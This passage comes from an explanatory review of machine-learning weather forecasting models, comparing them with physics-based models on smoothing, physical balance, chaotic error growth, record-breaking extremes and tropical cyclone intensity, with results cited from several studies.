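A machine-learning model can avoid averaging if its training rewards it for producing several realistic outcomes. Google DeepMind's GenCast does this by diffusion. During training, the program adds random noise to real weather states from the archive, and the network learns to remove it, given the two preceding states. To make a forecast, GenCast starts with pure noise and removes it over many passes. In the early passes, its best guess is close to an average. As the noise decreases, the field settles towards one outcome, and the remaining passes fill in the detail. In the example of the 60- or 140-knot cyclone, some members should end up near 60 knots and others near 140.

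Training on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) reaches the same goal in one pass per step. DeepMind's later model, FGN, makes just two forecasts of each case during training. Their score is their average distance from the outcome minus half the distance between them, and lower is better. Suppose the outcome is either 60 or 140 knots. If both forecasts are 100, each misses by 40 and the distance between them is zero, so the score is 40. If each forecast is independently 60 or 140 with equal chance, the average miss is still 40, but the forecasts differ by 40 on average, so the expected score is 20. Training therefore favours the realistic pair over the blurred one.

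This scoring evaluates each place separately. A model could therefore score well by getting the right range of winds at every grid point, yet still combine them into a speckled map that resembles no real storm. FGN largely avoids this because the same 32 random numbers drive the variation in all 87 million values of a forecast step. When Alet and colleagues scored averages and maximum values over areas from 120 to 3,828 km across, FGN beat GenCast by 8.7% on the averages and 7.5% on the maximum values.

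Spectra are more direct evidence that these ensembles keep detail. Selz and Craig found that, in forecasts of upper-level winds two to three days ahead, most machine-learning models began to lose energy relative to the IFS at scales between 1,000 and 500 km. FourCastNet was already low at 2,000 km, while GenCast did not lose energy until about 300 km. According to Alet and colleagues, FGN showed no blurring even at day 15 in fields such as surface temperature and humidity, though some smoother fields had a little too much energy at wavelengths around 100 km.

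There is less evidence for ECMWF's machine-learning ensemble, AIFS ENS. Workshop slides from GEWEX (2025), an international research programme on water and energy in the climate system, cite GenCast as evidence that machine-learning models can avoid smearing out long forecasts. They mention AIFS ENS as another such model. AIFS ENS uses CRPS training too, so the same argument applies.

Averaging the members of any ensemble smooths out their detail, so anyone interested in peak winds has to look at individual members or at probabilities.

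### Are the forecasts physically consistent?

In the real atmosphere, wind, pressure and vertical motion constrain one another. Away from the ground and outside the tropics, the wind blows roughly along lines of equal pressure because two forces nearly cancel: the push from high to low pressure, and the Coriolis force, which comes from the Earth's rotation. Meteorologists call this geostrophic balance. On a pressure surface, the balanced wind speed is

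V = (g / f) × slope of the surface

where g is gravity and f is the Coriolis parameter, about 0.0001 per second in the middle latitudes. If the 500 hPa surface drops by 60 metres over 300 km, the balanced wind is about 20 metres per second. The departures from balance matter as well. They are linked to air flowing together or apart, which makes air rise or sink and so produces much of the cloud and rain.

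A machine-learning model has to learn these links from examples. Bonavita found that Pangu-Weather's balanced winds weakened with lead time and that its departures from balance weakened faster. The ratio of divergence (air flowing together or apart) to rotation also fell steadily. This ratio stayed almost constant in the IFS and in a physics-based forecast on ERA5's coarser grid, so the coarser grid doesn't explain the fall. Over the sea, vertical motion calculated from Pangu-Weather's winds was about 40% weaker than in the coarser physics-based forecast and about 50% weaker than in the IFS.

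Such a map would show highs and lows in plausible places but too little of the motion that produces active weather. Bonavita's balance tests covered only one early model and a few days in September 2023. Still, one would expect this result from training on average error, because this motion is harder to predict than the balanced flow and a network lowers its average error by damping it.

Bris, the Norwegian regional model with a 2.5 km grid over the Nordic countries, had nearly the opposite fault. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues, 2026) compared its forecasts of Storm Poly, which struck the Netherlands on 5 July 2023, with those from MEPS. MEPS is the physics-based regional model that has the same grid spacing and supplied Bris's high-resolution training data.

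Bris did well by ordinary scores, with a lower wind RMSE than MEPS. Six hours ahead, it placed the storm's centre 17 km from the analysed position, compared with 14 km for MEPS, and its strongest wind was 23.5 metres per second, compared with 26.1 in MEPS and 26.4 in the analysis. Thirty hours ahead, it reduced the strong winds south of the centre by at least 10 metres per second.

Bris departed from geostrophic balance much more than MEPS did, and the departures grew with lead time. Pasquini and colleagues traced the imbalance to fine-scale noise. Geostrophic wind depends on the slope of the pressure surface, so tiny bumps between neighbouring grid points create steep false slopes. Averaging the fields over squares about 32 km wide removed most of the imbalance. Bris's winds were too smooth at wavelengths of 30–300 km and too noisy below about 20 km. At small scales, the rate at which air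 flowed together or apart also no longer matched the vertical motion.

The cause of the noise is uncertain. Bris trained on 43 years of weather at 31 km but only 3.3 years at 2.5 km, and Pasquini and colleagues suggest that this imbalance, or the structure of the network, may contribute. Some global models have a similar problem. *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (2023), a study of Storm Ciarán, found that uneven pressure fields in several machine-learning models led to noisy geostrophic winds. Smoothing removed this noise too, but the machine-learning models' peak winds were still weaker than those of the physics-based models.

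Noise also makes smoothing harder to measure, because false detail can replace lost detail so that total activity looks normal. FourCastNet, for example, gained small-scale energy between day 2 and day 6. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) therefore proposes comparing forecast and reference energy at each wavelength separately, and using a second measure to check whether the spectrum has the right shape. Smoothing shows up as too large a share of energy in the long waves, and noise as spikes in the short ones.

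Other tests are more favourable to the machine-learning models. In Bris's forecasts of Storm Poly, the winds and pressure gradients weakened together as lead time increased, so the storm was too weak but consistent on the large scale. Hakim and Masanam (2024), cited by Pasquini and colleagues, concluded that Pangu-Weather had learned realistic atmospheric dynamics. In one experiment, they disturbed only the pressure field of an atmosphere at rest, and the model developed winds that balanced it within about six hours. These results are compatible with Bonavita's, because a model can learn the balanced, large-scale flow well and still damp or distort departures from it.

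Ordinary users can see some inconsistencies. ECMWF lists cases where the AIFS forecast rain from a cloudless sky, though it doesn't generally consider this a major problem. An earlier version also forecast rain day after day at a few fixed points, including one in the English Fens, sometimes up to 25 mm in a day. ECMWF traced the fault to training that gave too much weight to soil moisture and corrected it in July 2025.

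### Tiny errors that fail to grow

In the butterfly effect, the best-known feature of the atmosphere's chaos, very small disturbances grow extremely fast inside thunderstorms, spread to larger scales, and after about two weeks affect even the largest weather patterns. This would limit forecasts even if they started from an almost perfect estimate of the atmosphere's state.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) tested whether Pangu-Weather reproduces the butterfly effect. They took five slightly different starting states from ECMWF's estimate of the uncertainty in its analysis, shrank the differences to a thousandth of their original size, and ran three-day forecasts. For comparison, they ran ICON, a German physics-based model, on a 20 km grid and on a 2.5 km grid, which is fine enough to simulate thunderstorms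 directly.

In ICON, the differences between the forecasts grew explosively within hours. In Pangu-Weather, the variance between them only roughly tripled in three days, and ended about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON. If the atmosphere behaved as Pangu-Weather does, ever better estimates of the starting conditions could extend forecasts without limit.

Selz and Craig repeated the test in 2026 with six machine-learning models, including one hybrid. Aurora and Pangu-Weather again showed no rapid growth. GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and the hybrid, NeuralGCM, did show some, but it came from numerical noise spread across the map, whereas the early growth in ICON occurred where rain was falling. The rapid growth in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM vanished when these models ran on ordinary processors instead of graphics processors. Very different networks failed in similar ways, so Selz and Craig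 think the likely cause is the training data, which contain little information on individual thunderstorms.

This failure matters less for today's forecasts than it would if they started from much smaller errors. Errors in current analyses are large enough to grow mainly through the slower development of whole weather systems, doubling about once a day. The butterfly effect would dominate only if analysis errors fell to roughly 10–20% of their present size. After about 48 hours, errors in all the models in the 2026 test grew at a similar rate to those in ICON. With realistic starting errors, Pangu-Weather's error growth was also mostly sound, although the differences between its forecasts shrank during the first day and their variance was about half of ICON's after three days.

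Because of that shortfall, an ensemble made by running a deterministic machine-learning model from slightly different analyses will probably have members that are too alike, making the forecast too confident. GenCast and FGN also add new random variation at every step, but Selz and Craig held it fixed for GenCast to isolate the effect of the starting errors. Their test is therefore weak evidence about the spread of GenCast's forecasts in normal use. Both studies used a single starting date, 26 June 2021, chosen for its strong thunderstorms over North America.

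### Stability and skill beyond two weeks

A 30-day forecast in six-hour steps runs the network 120 times, with each output becoming the next input. A small flaw can grow until the forecast no longer resembles weather. During the development of FGN, one trained network produced several such unstable forecasts, which Alet and colleagues noticed in the average spectra for 2022. They replaced it with a network trained from a different random start, which did not have this problem. Both networks had the same design and training data, so one network's stability does not guarantee that a retrained one will be stable.

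Developers can also train models for stability. *Learning more physically realistic dynamics in machine-learning based weather forecasting with latent-space constraints* (2025) compares two versions of a model in 30-day forecasts started on every day of 2020. Training for one version also constrained the network's compressed internal description of the atmosphere. That version kept a steadier geostrophic balance, though both remained broadly balanced.

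No model, however stable, can predict the weather on a particular day more than about two weeks ahead, so subseasonal forecasts give weekly averages or probabilities. Their limited skill comes from slow influences such as ocean temperatures, the stratosphere and the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of tropical storms that travels eastward over one to two months. Forecasts at this range correlate only weakly with the outcome. If the correlation is 0.3, the single forecast with the lowest squared error keeps just 9% of the natural variance and hardly differs from the normal climate, so ensembles are essential.

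The studies reviewed by Messori and colleagues suggest that machine-learning models compete best at the longest of these lead times:

| Forecast | Result compared with physics-based models |
|---|---|
| Madden–Julian Oscillation | Two machine-learning models matched ECMWF's from three weeks onwards |
| Persistent disturbances of the stratosphere | Two machine-learning models were better beyond about 25 days and worse before that |
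| Cold events in Eurasia | FuXi-S2S, a subseasonal version of FuXi, had skill three to four weeks ahead, longer than physics-based models |
| Heatwaves in central Europe | A simpler machine-learning method was competitive beyond two weeks but captured extreme values poorly |
| Temperature in the western United States | Machine-learning models were better on average but made most of their worst forecasts during cold waves |

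In the last two results, as at shorter lead times, the forecasts are good on average but weak on extremes. FuXi-S2S was also less skilful at forecasting a cold event whose unusual circulation had few precedents in its training data.

Correcting the bias of either kind of model has produced the strongest results so far. Messori and colleagues describe work by Guan and colleagues (2026), who used machine learning to adjust the probabilities from both ECMWF's physics-based subseasonal model and the AIFS. The adjustment improved the large majority of forecasts, including those of extremes. In ECMWF's 2025 real-time forecasting competition, the corrected system ranked first for every variable and lead time, ahead of six operational weather centres and the uncorrected AIFS.

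## Can machine-learning models forecast record-breaking weather?

Unlike common extremes, a record has no local precedent in a machine-learning model's training data. To forecast one, the model has to produce a value outside the range it was trained on for that place, and training doesn't measure its errors on such values. Messori and colleagues describe a 2019 demonstration in which Scher and Messori trained a neural network on a simple chaotic system of three equations. The network reproduced the system almost perfectly when trained on its full range of behaviour, but when they left part of that range out of the training data, it did very badly on the missing part.

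A physics-based model solves the same equations whether or not the weather has a precedent, which suggests it should forecast records better than a machine-learning model. But weather that sets a record in one place may be ordinary in another, and a global machine-learning model trains on data from both.

### The records of 2018 and 2020

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of record-breaking weather over all land outside Antarctica. For each grid cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They counted any value beyond those limits in 2018 or 2020 as a record. With two readings a day, 2020 had 162,751 heat records (about one per 1,100 readings), 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The records are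 far from independent, because one heatwave can set records in many neighbouring cells for days.

The test compared ECMWF's single physics-based forecast, HRES, with three deterministic machine-learning models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had a lower temperature RMSE than HRES at most lead times, and all three machine-learning models had a lower wind RMSE. But HRES was more accurate for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and shrank after day 5. The results for 2018 were similar.

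The machine-learning models forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records. In two-day forecasts, their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather beat the old record, as if each place had a soft cap on its forecasts. HRES also underestimated heat and wind records, but much less, and its errors on cold records hardly depended on the margin. The machine-learning models also predicted too few records and tended to miss the same ones, so combining them would probably not help much.

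Zhang and colleagues conclude that these machine-learning models have a structural problem with extrapolation. In an interview for *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), Fischer called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly.

### Smoothing can look like failed extrapolation

The growing underestimation has another possible explanation. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that even a perfect forecast of the average outcome will underestimate events selected because they turned out extreme. If the weather follows a bell curve, and r is again the correlation between the forecast and the outcome, then for an event x standard deviations above normal

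average shortfall = (1 − r²) × x

If r is 0.95, the forecast is 0.29 standard deviations too low on average when x is 3, and 0.39 too low when x is 4. The shortfall grows in proportion to x, even though this forecaster knows the exact odds of every outcome. An undamped forecast, which is closer to what HRES provides, has a shortfall of (1 − r) × x, about half as large. Smoothing alone could therefore produce much of the pattern in the 2020 records, so the pattern isn't enough to determine whether the models can extrapolate.

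Zhang and colleagues also tested an operational version of GraphCast, fine-tuned on ECMWF analyses from 2016 to 2021. Those years include both test years, so the records were in its training data, but it still did worse than HRES on them. A lack of precedents can't easily explain this result, though a short period of fine-tuning may have given such rare values little weight.

The results also depend on the reference data. In the main test, the machine-learning models were scored against ERA5, while HRES was scored against ECMWF's operational analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, using the same reference for every model. For the heat and cold records in ERA5, all three machine-learning models had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, but larger errors when measured against the operational analysis. Many heat records also appeared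 in only one of the two references. ERA5 had 7,754 on this grid and the analysis had 4,102, but only 2,548 were in both.

HRES had the smallest errors on observed wind records with either reference, so its advantage is better established for wind records than for temperature records. Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with the operational GraphCast only where both had forecast a record, to avoid selecting cases by outcome, and HRES was again more accurate. Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar check with the standard versions of the machine-learning models. The ranking for heat still depended on the reference, and the machine-learning models were more accurate than HRES for wind when ERA5 was the reference.

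### How ensembles do on records

All the models in the 2020 test produce a single, smoothed forecast. Olivetti, a researcher not involved in the study, described them to Tandon as an "older generation". Zhang and colleagues expected machine-learning ensembles to have similar trouble, because they train on the same historical data. Two studies from October 2026 tested this, with results mostly favourable to the ensembles.

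Wessel and colleagues compared the operational versions of two Google DeepMind ensembles, GenCast and FGN, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They tested forecasts of heat over land in 2022, made up to five days ahead, using ECMWF's operational analysis as the reference. They also corrected the physics-based ensemble's 2022 forecasts with simple statistics fitted to its 2018 and 2019 forecasts. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurs and 0 if not.

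| | Physics-based ensemble | Same, corrected | GenCast | FGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat records above every ensemble member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Improvement in Brier score, three days ahead | Baseline | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records observed per record forecast, three days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | About 0.95 | 0.97 |

The raw physics-based ensemble missed about two in five records entirely. During the July 2022 heatwave, all 50 of its members forecast too low a temperature for London, even 12 hours ahead. The statistical correction reduced the share of missed records to that of the machine-learning ensembles, so bias and too little spread caused most of those misses. But the corrected ensemble predicted records too often.

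Measurements from 5,778 weather stations support the result, though the difference is smaller. The machine-learning ensembles missed 50–52% of station records entirely, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score at some lead times. The test also wasn't purely one of extrapolation. It defined records by the weather of 1979–2017, but FGN's training data ran through 2021 and may have included local precedents for some of the 2022 heat.

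Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided that problem by using records from 1979 to 2021. They tested four machine-learning ensembles on a 1.5-degree grid: FGN, a small version of GenCast, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast. Their main score is a CRPS that replaces every value below the old record with the record itself. If the record is 40 °C, ensemble members forecasting 37, 39 and 42 °C are scored as 40, 40 and 42 °C, so only differences beyond the record count. The score covers all days, including days when no record was broken, so it penalises false alarms.

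All four models beat the physics-based ensemble on temperature records when measured against ERA5. Two days ahead, their scores were 18–34% better for heat and 34–41% better for cold. By day 10, the advantage had shrunk to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind records two days ahead, three of the models scored 16–19% better than the ensemble, but the small GenCast scored 29% worse.

The machine-learning models' advantage for heat grew to 55–62% when the threshold was two standard deviations beyond the old record. This is weaker evidence of extrapolation than it appears, because only 28 readings were that hot and several may belong to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble also predicted such heat about eight times too often, so most of the machine-learning models' advantage came from fewer false alarms. On those 28 readings, FGN's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the physics-based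 ensemble's.

The evidence from record cold is more convincing. All four machine-learning ensembles did better than the physics-based ensemble on the 203 readings that were at least two standard deviations below the old cold record. FGN's score on these readings was about half the physics-based ensemble's (lower is better).

The physics-based ensemble predicted too few heat records in one study and far too many deep ones in the other, but the two studies used different reference data and grids. Both took their thresholds from ERA5, whose climate differs somewhat from that of the current IFS. Van Velthoven and colleagues suspect that this mismatch accounts for part of the machine-learning models' growing advantage on heat. When they used the operational analysis as the reference, the three models trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than the physics-based ensemble just beyond the old heat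 record, though mostly better on the deepest records.

Together, the two studies show that the poor results of deterministic models on temperature records do not extend to ensembles. They don't show why the ensembles do better, and they cover only one year.

### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

A more direct test of extrapolation is to remove extremes from the training data and see whether the model can still predict them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this with FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). A gray swan is a physically possible event that is absent from the historical record.

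The researchers removed from the training data every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This cut a quarter of the data, including nearly all tropical cyclones of category 3 or higher. A control set of the same size kept those storms and left out other data at random. Two more sets left out strong cyclones from a single region, one from the western Pacific and the other from the North Atlantic. The researchers trained five networks from scratch on each of these four sets and on the full data, 25 in all. They tested the networks on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 with central pressures below 970 hPa in ERA5, which corresponds roughly to category 5.

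| Removed from training | Forecasts of the category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Other data, at random | About the same |
| Strong cyclones everywhere | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in one ocean basin | Storms in that basin intensified, many to well below 970 hPa, but less accurately than with the full data |

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 mph in 24 hours. The team ran 255 forecasts of the storm with each version. Nearly all those from the full and control versions reached category 5 pressure, but about a day late. In every forecast from the version trained without strong cyclones, the storm first weakened, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. When this version's forecasts started after a storm's pressure had fallen below the 988 hPa limit, the storm weakened back towards the range in the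 training data.

This experiment is better evidence of failed extrapolation than the errors on the 2020 records, because it rules out two other explanations. Smoothing cannot explain the results, since every version had the same design and error measure, and neither can less training data, since the control version did well.

The version trained without strong cyclones was as good as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and cyclone tracks, so a model with this weakness could pass most standard tests. Its training data still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help it forecast strong tropical cyclones. Storms outside the tropics get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released by condensing moisture. As a result, pressure and wind are related differently in the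 two types of storm.

Removing strong cyclones from a single basin did much less harm. The North Atlantic was a fairly easy test because it accounted for only about 9% of the removed data, compared with 51% for the western Pacific. But even the version trained without strong western Pacific storms matched the full version on 3 of the 13 test storms there. FourCastNet evidently generalized from strong cyclones in one ocean to those in another.

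Sun and colleagues expect other machine-learning models to have the same limit, but they tested only one early deterministic model. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examines ensembles from GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and their advantage was larger near cyclones than over the whole globe. That result doesn't test extrapolation in the same way, because the models' training data still included strong cyclones.

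### The Dubai storm and translocation

On 16 April 2024, extreme rain flooded Dubai. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, report 144 mm at the city's airport, about a year and a half's worth, and 259.5 mm in 24 hours at the wettest station in the country. In ERA5, the average over a 100 km square around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value for that area in the training data from 1979 to 2020 was 33 mm.

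*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast and AIFS both predicted more than 50 mm five days before the storm. GraphCast predicted over 40 mm eight days ahead. FuXi had the timing and location right but predicted only about 25 mm at five days. It predicted 44 mm one day ahead, so smoothing rather than the lack of a local precedent probably explains most of its earlier shortfall. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm quite accurately, so this case doesn't show that machine learning was better.

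Sun and colleagues (2026) consider two ways in which a model could have forecast the Dubai rain. In extrapolation, the model infers what stronger rain in Dubai would look like from weaker rain there. In translocation, it applies relationships learned from similar storms in other regions. The Dubai rain came from a common type of low-pressure system, and such systems had produced as much rain or more elsewhere between 20 and 50 degrees north. Even near Dubai, the southerly wind and the humidity each had precedents, but their combination did not, and it carried an exceptional amount of moisture northwards.

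To find out which explanation was right, the team fine-tuned GraphCast on altered data. They capped rain from similar storms everywhere else at 30 mm in 12 hours and left the Dubai data unchanged. The model's forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm, although the cap should have made little difference if GraphCast had been extrapolating from local rain. The model still predicted the winds and pressure well, and its global accuracy barely changed.

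This is good evidence that rain in other regions shaped the Dubai forecast, but weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate. The altered data left out heavy rain and also trained the network to predict no more than 30 mm from storms of this type. A network trained without those storms might behave differently, but retraining GraphCast from scratch would have been very expensive.

The team also checked five storms from 2020 to 2023 that were among the wettest of their kind in the northern hemisphere, with more than 90 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30–60 mm, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. It therefore underestimated extremes that had precedents, but got an unprecedented one in Dubai nearly right. Forecast accuracy may depend more on how extreme an event is by world standards than on whether it breaks a local record.

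Sun and colleagues call an event like the Dubai storm a regional gray swan, because similar storms of equal strength exist elsewhere in the training data. A global gray swan is stronger than any similar event in the training data. The records of 2018 and 2020 were defined separately for each place and month, so they probably include many regional gray swans. A January record may even be a normal April temperature in the same place.

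### Three records with mixed results

Messori and colleagues summarise case studies of three other records. In each, the machine-learning models did better on some aspects of the event and the physics-based models did better on others.

| Event | Machine-learning models | Physics-based models |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific Northwest heatwave, 2021 | Similar to HRES at individual places, but larger errors over the whole area and period | HRES was better at short lead times but worse on the sharp cooling after the peak |
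| US cold front, December 2022 | Better timing and position three to four days ahead, but the temperature contrast was far too weak | The front moved too slowly, but high-resolution models had a sharper contrast |
| Henan rain, July 2021 | GraphCast was better on the location of the rain and, a few days ahead, on its timing | HRES was closer to the total amount |

The heatwave broke national records by several degrees. Pasche and colleagues (2025) note that HRES did not have the same advantage at short lead times in ordinary summers, and they interpret the difference as poor extrapolation by GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Smoothing is a weaker explanation here than at longer lead times, because forecasts a day or two ahead lose less variability.

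The cold front crossed the High Plains of the United States and lowered the temperature at one place by 13.8 °C in ten seconds. No model with a 28 km grid could show such a drop. Even a physics-based simulation with a 600-metre grid moved the front too slowly, although it improved the front's structure. Schumacher and colleagues speculate that the machine-learning models got the timing right because they had learned how fast such fronts usually move. If so, relying on past weather helped the models predict the front's speed but may also have prevented them from showing how unusual the front was.

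The rain in Henan broke China's record for a single hour. GraphCast and FuXi both predicted the large-scale conditions behind it, including the position of a typhoon and the flow of moist air. But GraphCast predicted too little rain even when its forecast started as the event began.

All three cases involve deterministic models. GenEPS, a machine-learning ensemble, gave better probabilities than ECMWF's ensemble during an exceptional heatwave in northern China in June 2023, although both ensembles' averages were too cool in the northeast.

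### Records in a warming climate

Van Velthoven and colleagues cite research showing that heat records over land are now broken several times more often than they would be in a stable climate. The 2020 data contained about five heat records for every cold record. Translocation may help for a while, because heat that is new in one region may already have occurred in a hotter one. But it cannot help when the hottest regions break their own records, or when warming produces combinations of heat and moisture that have never occurred anywhere.

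*Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) compares machine-learning models with a physics-based model, MPAS-A, in simulations of past, present and future climate versions of the 2017 storm that damaged California's Oroville Dam. In the future climate, two versions of FourCastNet lost almost all of the difference from the present-day storm within 24 hours. Even for the smaller change from the past to the present climate, the machine-learning models showed a weaker effect than MPAS-A, especially over land.

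The test covered one storm and assumes that MPAS-A responds correctly to warming. The 2025 cyclone study also cites more encouraging research by Rackow and colleagues, in which machine-learning models were fairly robust in short forecasts under climate change. A forecast for the next few days starts from an analysis that already includes the warmer air and sea, so the model has to maintain that warmth rather than predict it.

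### Proposed remedies

The most obvious remedy is to add simulated extremes to the training data. Physics-based models can produce storms and heatwaves stronger than any on record, for example by rerunning an extreme event many times with small changes to its starting conditions. Zhang and colleagues cite the cyclone experiment as evidence because FourCastNet forecast category 5 storms much better when its training data included strong storms. But those were real storms from ERA5, and whether simulated ones would work as well is largely untested. Sun and colleagues also note that placing an artificial cyclone in a realistic global atmosphere could make the forecasts unphysical.

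Methods for producing such storms are improving. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) found small changes to the starting conditions for Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. These changes turned it into a storm with a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, but with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. They propose using such storms as training data, among other things.

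A network may also be able to generate the missing extremes. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a rainfall generator trained without the 96 most extreme storm periods in the dataset, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen still produced storms as long and intense as many of those left out, which shows that a network can generate rain beyond its training range. But it was given each storm's initial rainfall and instructed to produce an extreme storm, so the result doesn't show that a network can forecast when such rain will occur.

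Giving rare events more weight in training is simpler, but it can only help with events that are in the data. Another common suggestion is to add physical laws to the model. In a tropical cyclone, the pull towards the low pressure at the centre should nearly balance the outward forces on the rotating air. FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre. But the version trained on all cyclones broke it about as badly as the version trained without strong ones, while forecasting strong storms much better. Enforcing the balance might therefore make forecasts more realistic without making them better at predicting unprecedented storms.

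Extreme-value statistics provides formulas for estimating the probability of events more extreme than any in the data. Zhang and colleagues suggest building such methods into training but report no test of this. The formulas can give very uncertain estimates when records are short. Sun and colleagues used one to estimate that Dubai should expect a day as wet as the one in 2024 once in 154 years, with a 90% range from 38 to about 140,000 years.

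Hybrids of machine-learning and physics-based models have the most evidence behind them, though little of it concerns records. Messori and colleagues describe a Chinese system that steers the large-scale flow in a physics-based model towards FuXi's forecast. It combined FuXi's more accurate cyclone tracks and rain patterns with the physics-based model's more accurate intensities for both. That would address the fault in the Henan forecasts, where GraphCast put the rain in the right place but predicted too little. Messori and colleagues caution that hybrids can also lose skill in extreme or unusual conditions. For example, a statistical correction learns from past errors, and there may be few comparable to those in forecasts of a record.

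## Why do many machine-learning models underestimate tropical cyclone intensity?

General-purpose machine-learning models predict the path of a tropical cyclone at least as well as global physics-based models, but they usually underestimate its intensity. The error appears in every ocean basin, often within the first 12 hours of the forecast, and is largest for the strongest storms. Its causes are hard to separate because most of these models share the same training archive, grid spacing and error measure. A few experiments that changed one of these and kept the rest nearly the same suggest that the archive and the training procedure are the main causes.

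### How weak the forecast storms are

The weather service of Guangdong, on China's southern coast, began using Pangu-Weather daily in May 2023. In *Comparison of AI and NWP Models in Operational Severe Weather Forecasting*, Shi, Hu and colleagues checked its forecasts for 13 storms in the northwest Pacific between May and October that year. They compared the strongest forecast wind within 500 km of each storm's centre with the China Meteorological Administration's real-time estimate. The table gives the mean absolute error in metres per second.

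| Lead time | GFS | IFS | Pangu-Weather, started from ECMWF's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 6.0 | 9.7 | 13.8 |
| 48 hours | 6.7 | 9.4 | 15.6 |
| 72 hours | 7.8 | 10.0 | 16.5 |
| 120 hours | 9.0 | 10.5 | 17.5 |

Pangu-Weather's intensity errors were about twice those of the GFS and one and a half times those of the IFS. All three models underestimated storm intensity on average, but Pangu-Weather underestimated winds by an average of more than 10 metres per second, in storms whose winds averaged about 35 metres per second. Its track forecasts were more accurate than the IFS's from 36 hours onwards. Four days ahead, its average position error was 188 km, compared with 224 km for the IFS.

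Of the two physics-based models, the IFS forecasts most kinds of weather more accurately than the GFS, but its cyclone intensity errors here were up to 60% larger. A machine-learning model that matches the IFS on cyclone intensity may therefore still be much less accurate than the GFS.

Pangu-Weather's error grows with storm strength. Shi and colleagues found that for typhoons with winds above 51 metres per second (99 knots), its forecasts levelled off at about 30 metres per second (58 knots), so a forecaster could not have used the predicted wind alone to tell a dangerous typhoon from an exceptional one. The forecast winds were below hurricane strength. On the Chinese scale, a super typhoon was forecast as a severe tropical storm, three grades lower.

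Tests of other models in other oceans gave similar results. Sahu, Sandeep and Kodamana, in *Evaluating Global Machine Learning Models for Tropical Cyclone Dynamics and Thermodynamics*, tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and FourCastNetV2 on 50 cyclones from 2022, ten in each of five ocean basins. All four predicted weaker winds than the physics-based models in every basin. Three days ahead, the machine-learning models' winds were too low by as much as 15–18 metres per second, while those of the GFS, a physics-based model, were typically 5–10 metres per second too low in some regions.

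Judged by central pressure, physics-based models do not always produce stronger storms than machine-learning models. In the North Indian Ocean, Sahu and colleagues found that the average central pressure of storms at their peak was 982 hPa in the GFS forecasts and about 992 hPa in those from the IFS, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora. The UK Met Office's physics-based model and FourCastNetV2 had the weakest storms, at 996 hPa. These averages cover only ten storms, but global physics-based models can also make cyclones too weak.

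Gomez and colleagues used TCBench, the cyclone benchmark, to compare raw forecasts from global models, both machine-learning and physics-based, with a simple forecast that a storm's wind will not change. For the cyclones of 2023, the models generally had larger intensity errors than the simple forecast at short lead times. From about 72 hours ahead, all of them except FourCastNetV2 had smaller errors.

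The early results partly reflect the intensity at which each forecast starts. If a storm has winds of 100 knots but the model's analysis shows 65, the model starts 35 knots too low, whereas the simple forecast starts at the observed 100. A model could therefore have larger errors than the simple forecast and still predict the change in intensity well.

Gomez and colleagues also found that most of the models had little or no skill at predicting rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. The clearest exceptions were a Google DeepMind model trained specifically on cyclones and a version of Pangu-Weather with statistically corrected output.

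When NOAA launched AIGFS in December 2025, it acknowledged that the first version makes cyclone intensity forecasts worse, according to the announcement reprinted in WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). In the same announcement, NOAA's administrator praised the new models' accuracy on "large-scale weather and tropical tracks", as insideHPC reported.

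### The coarse grid

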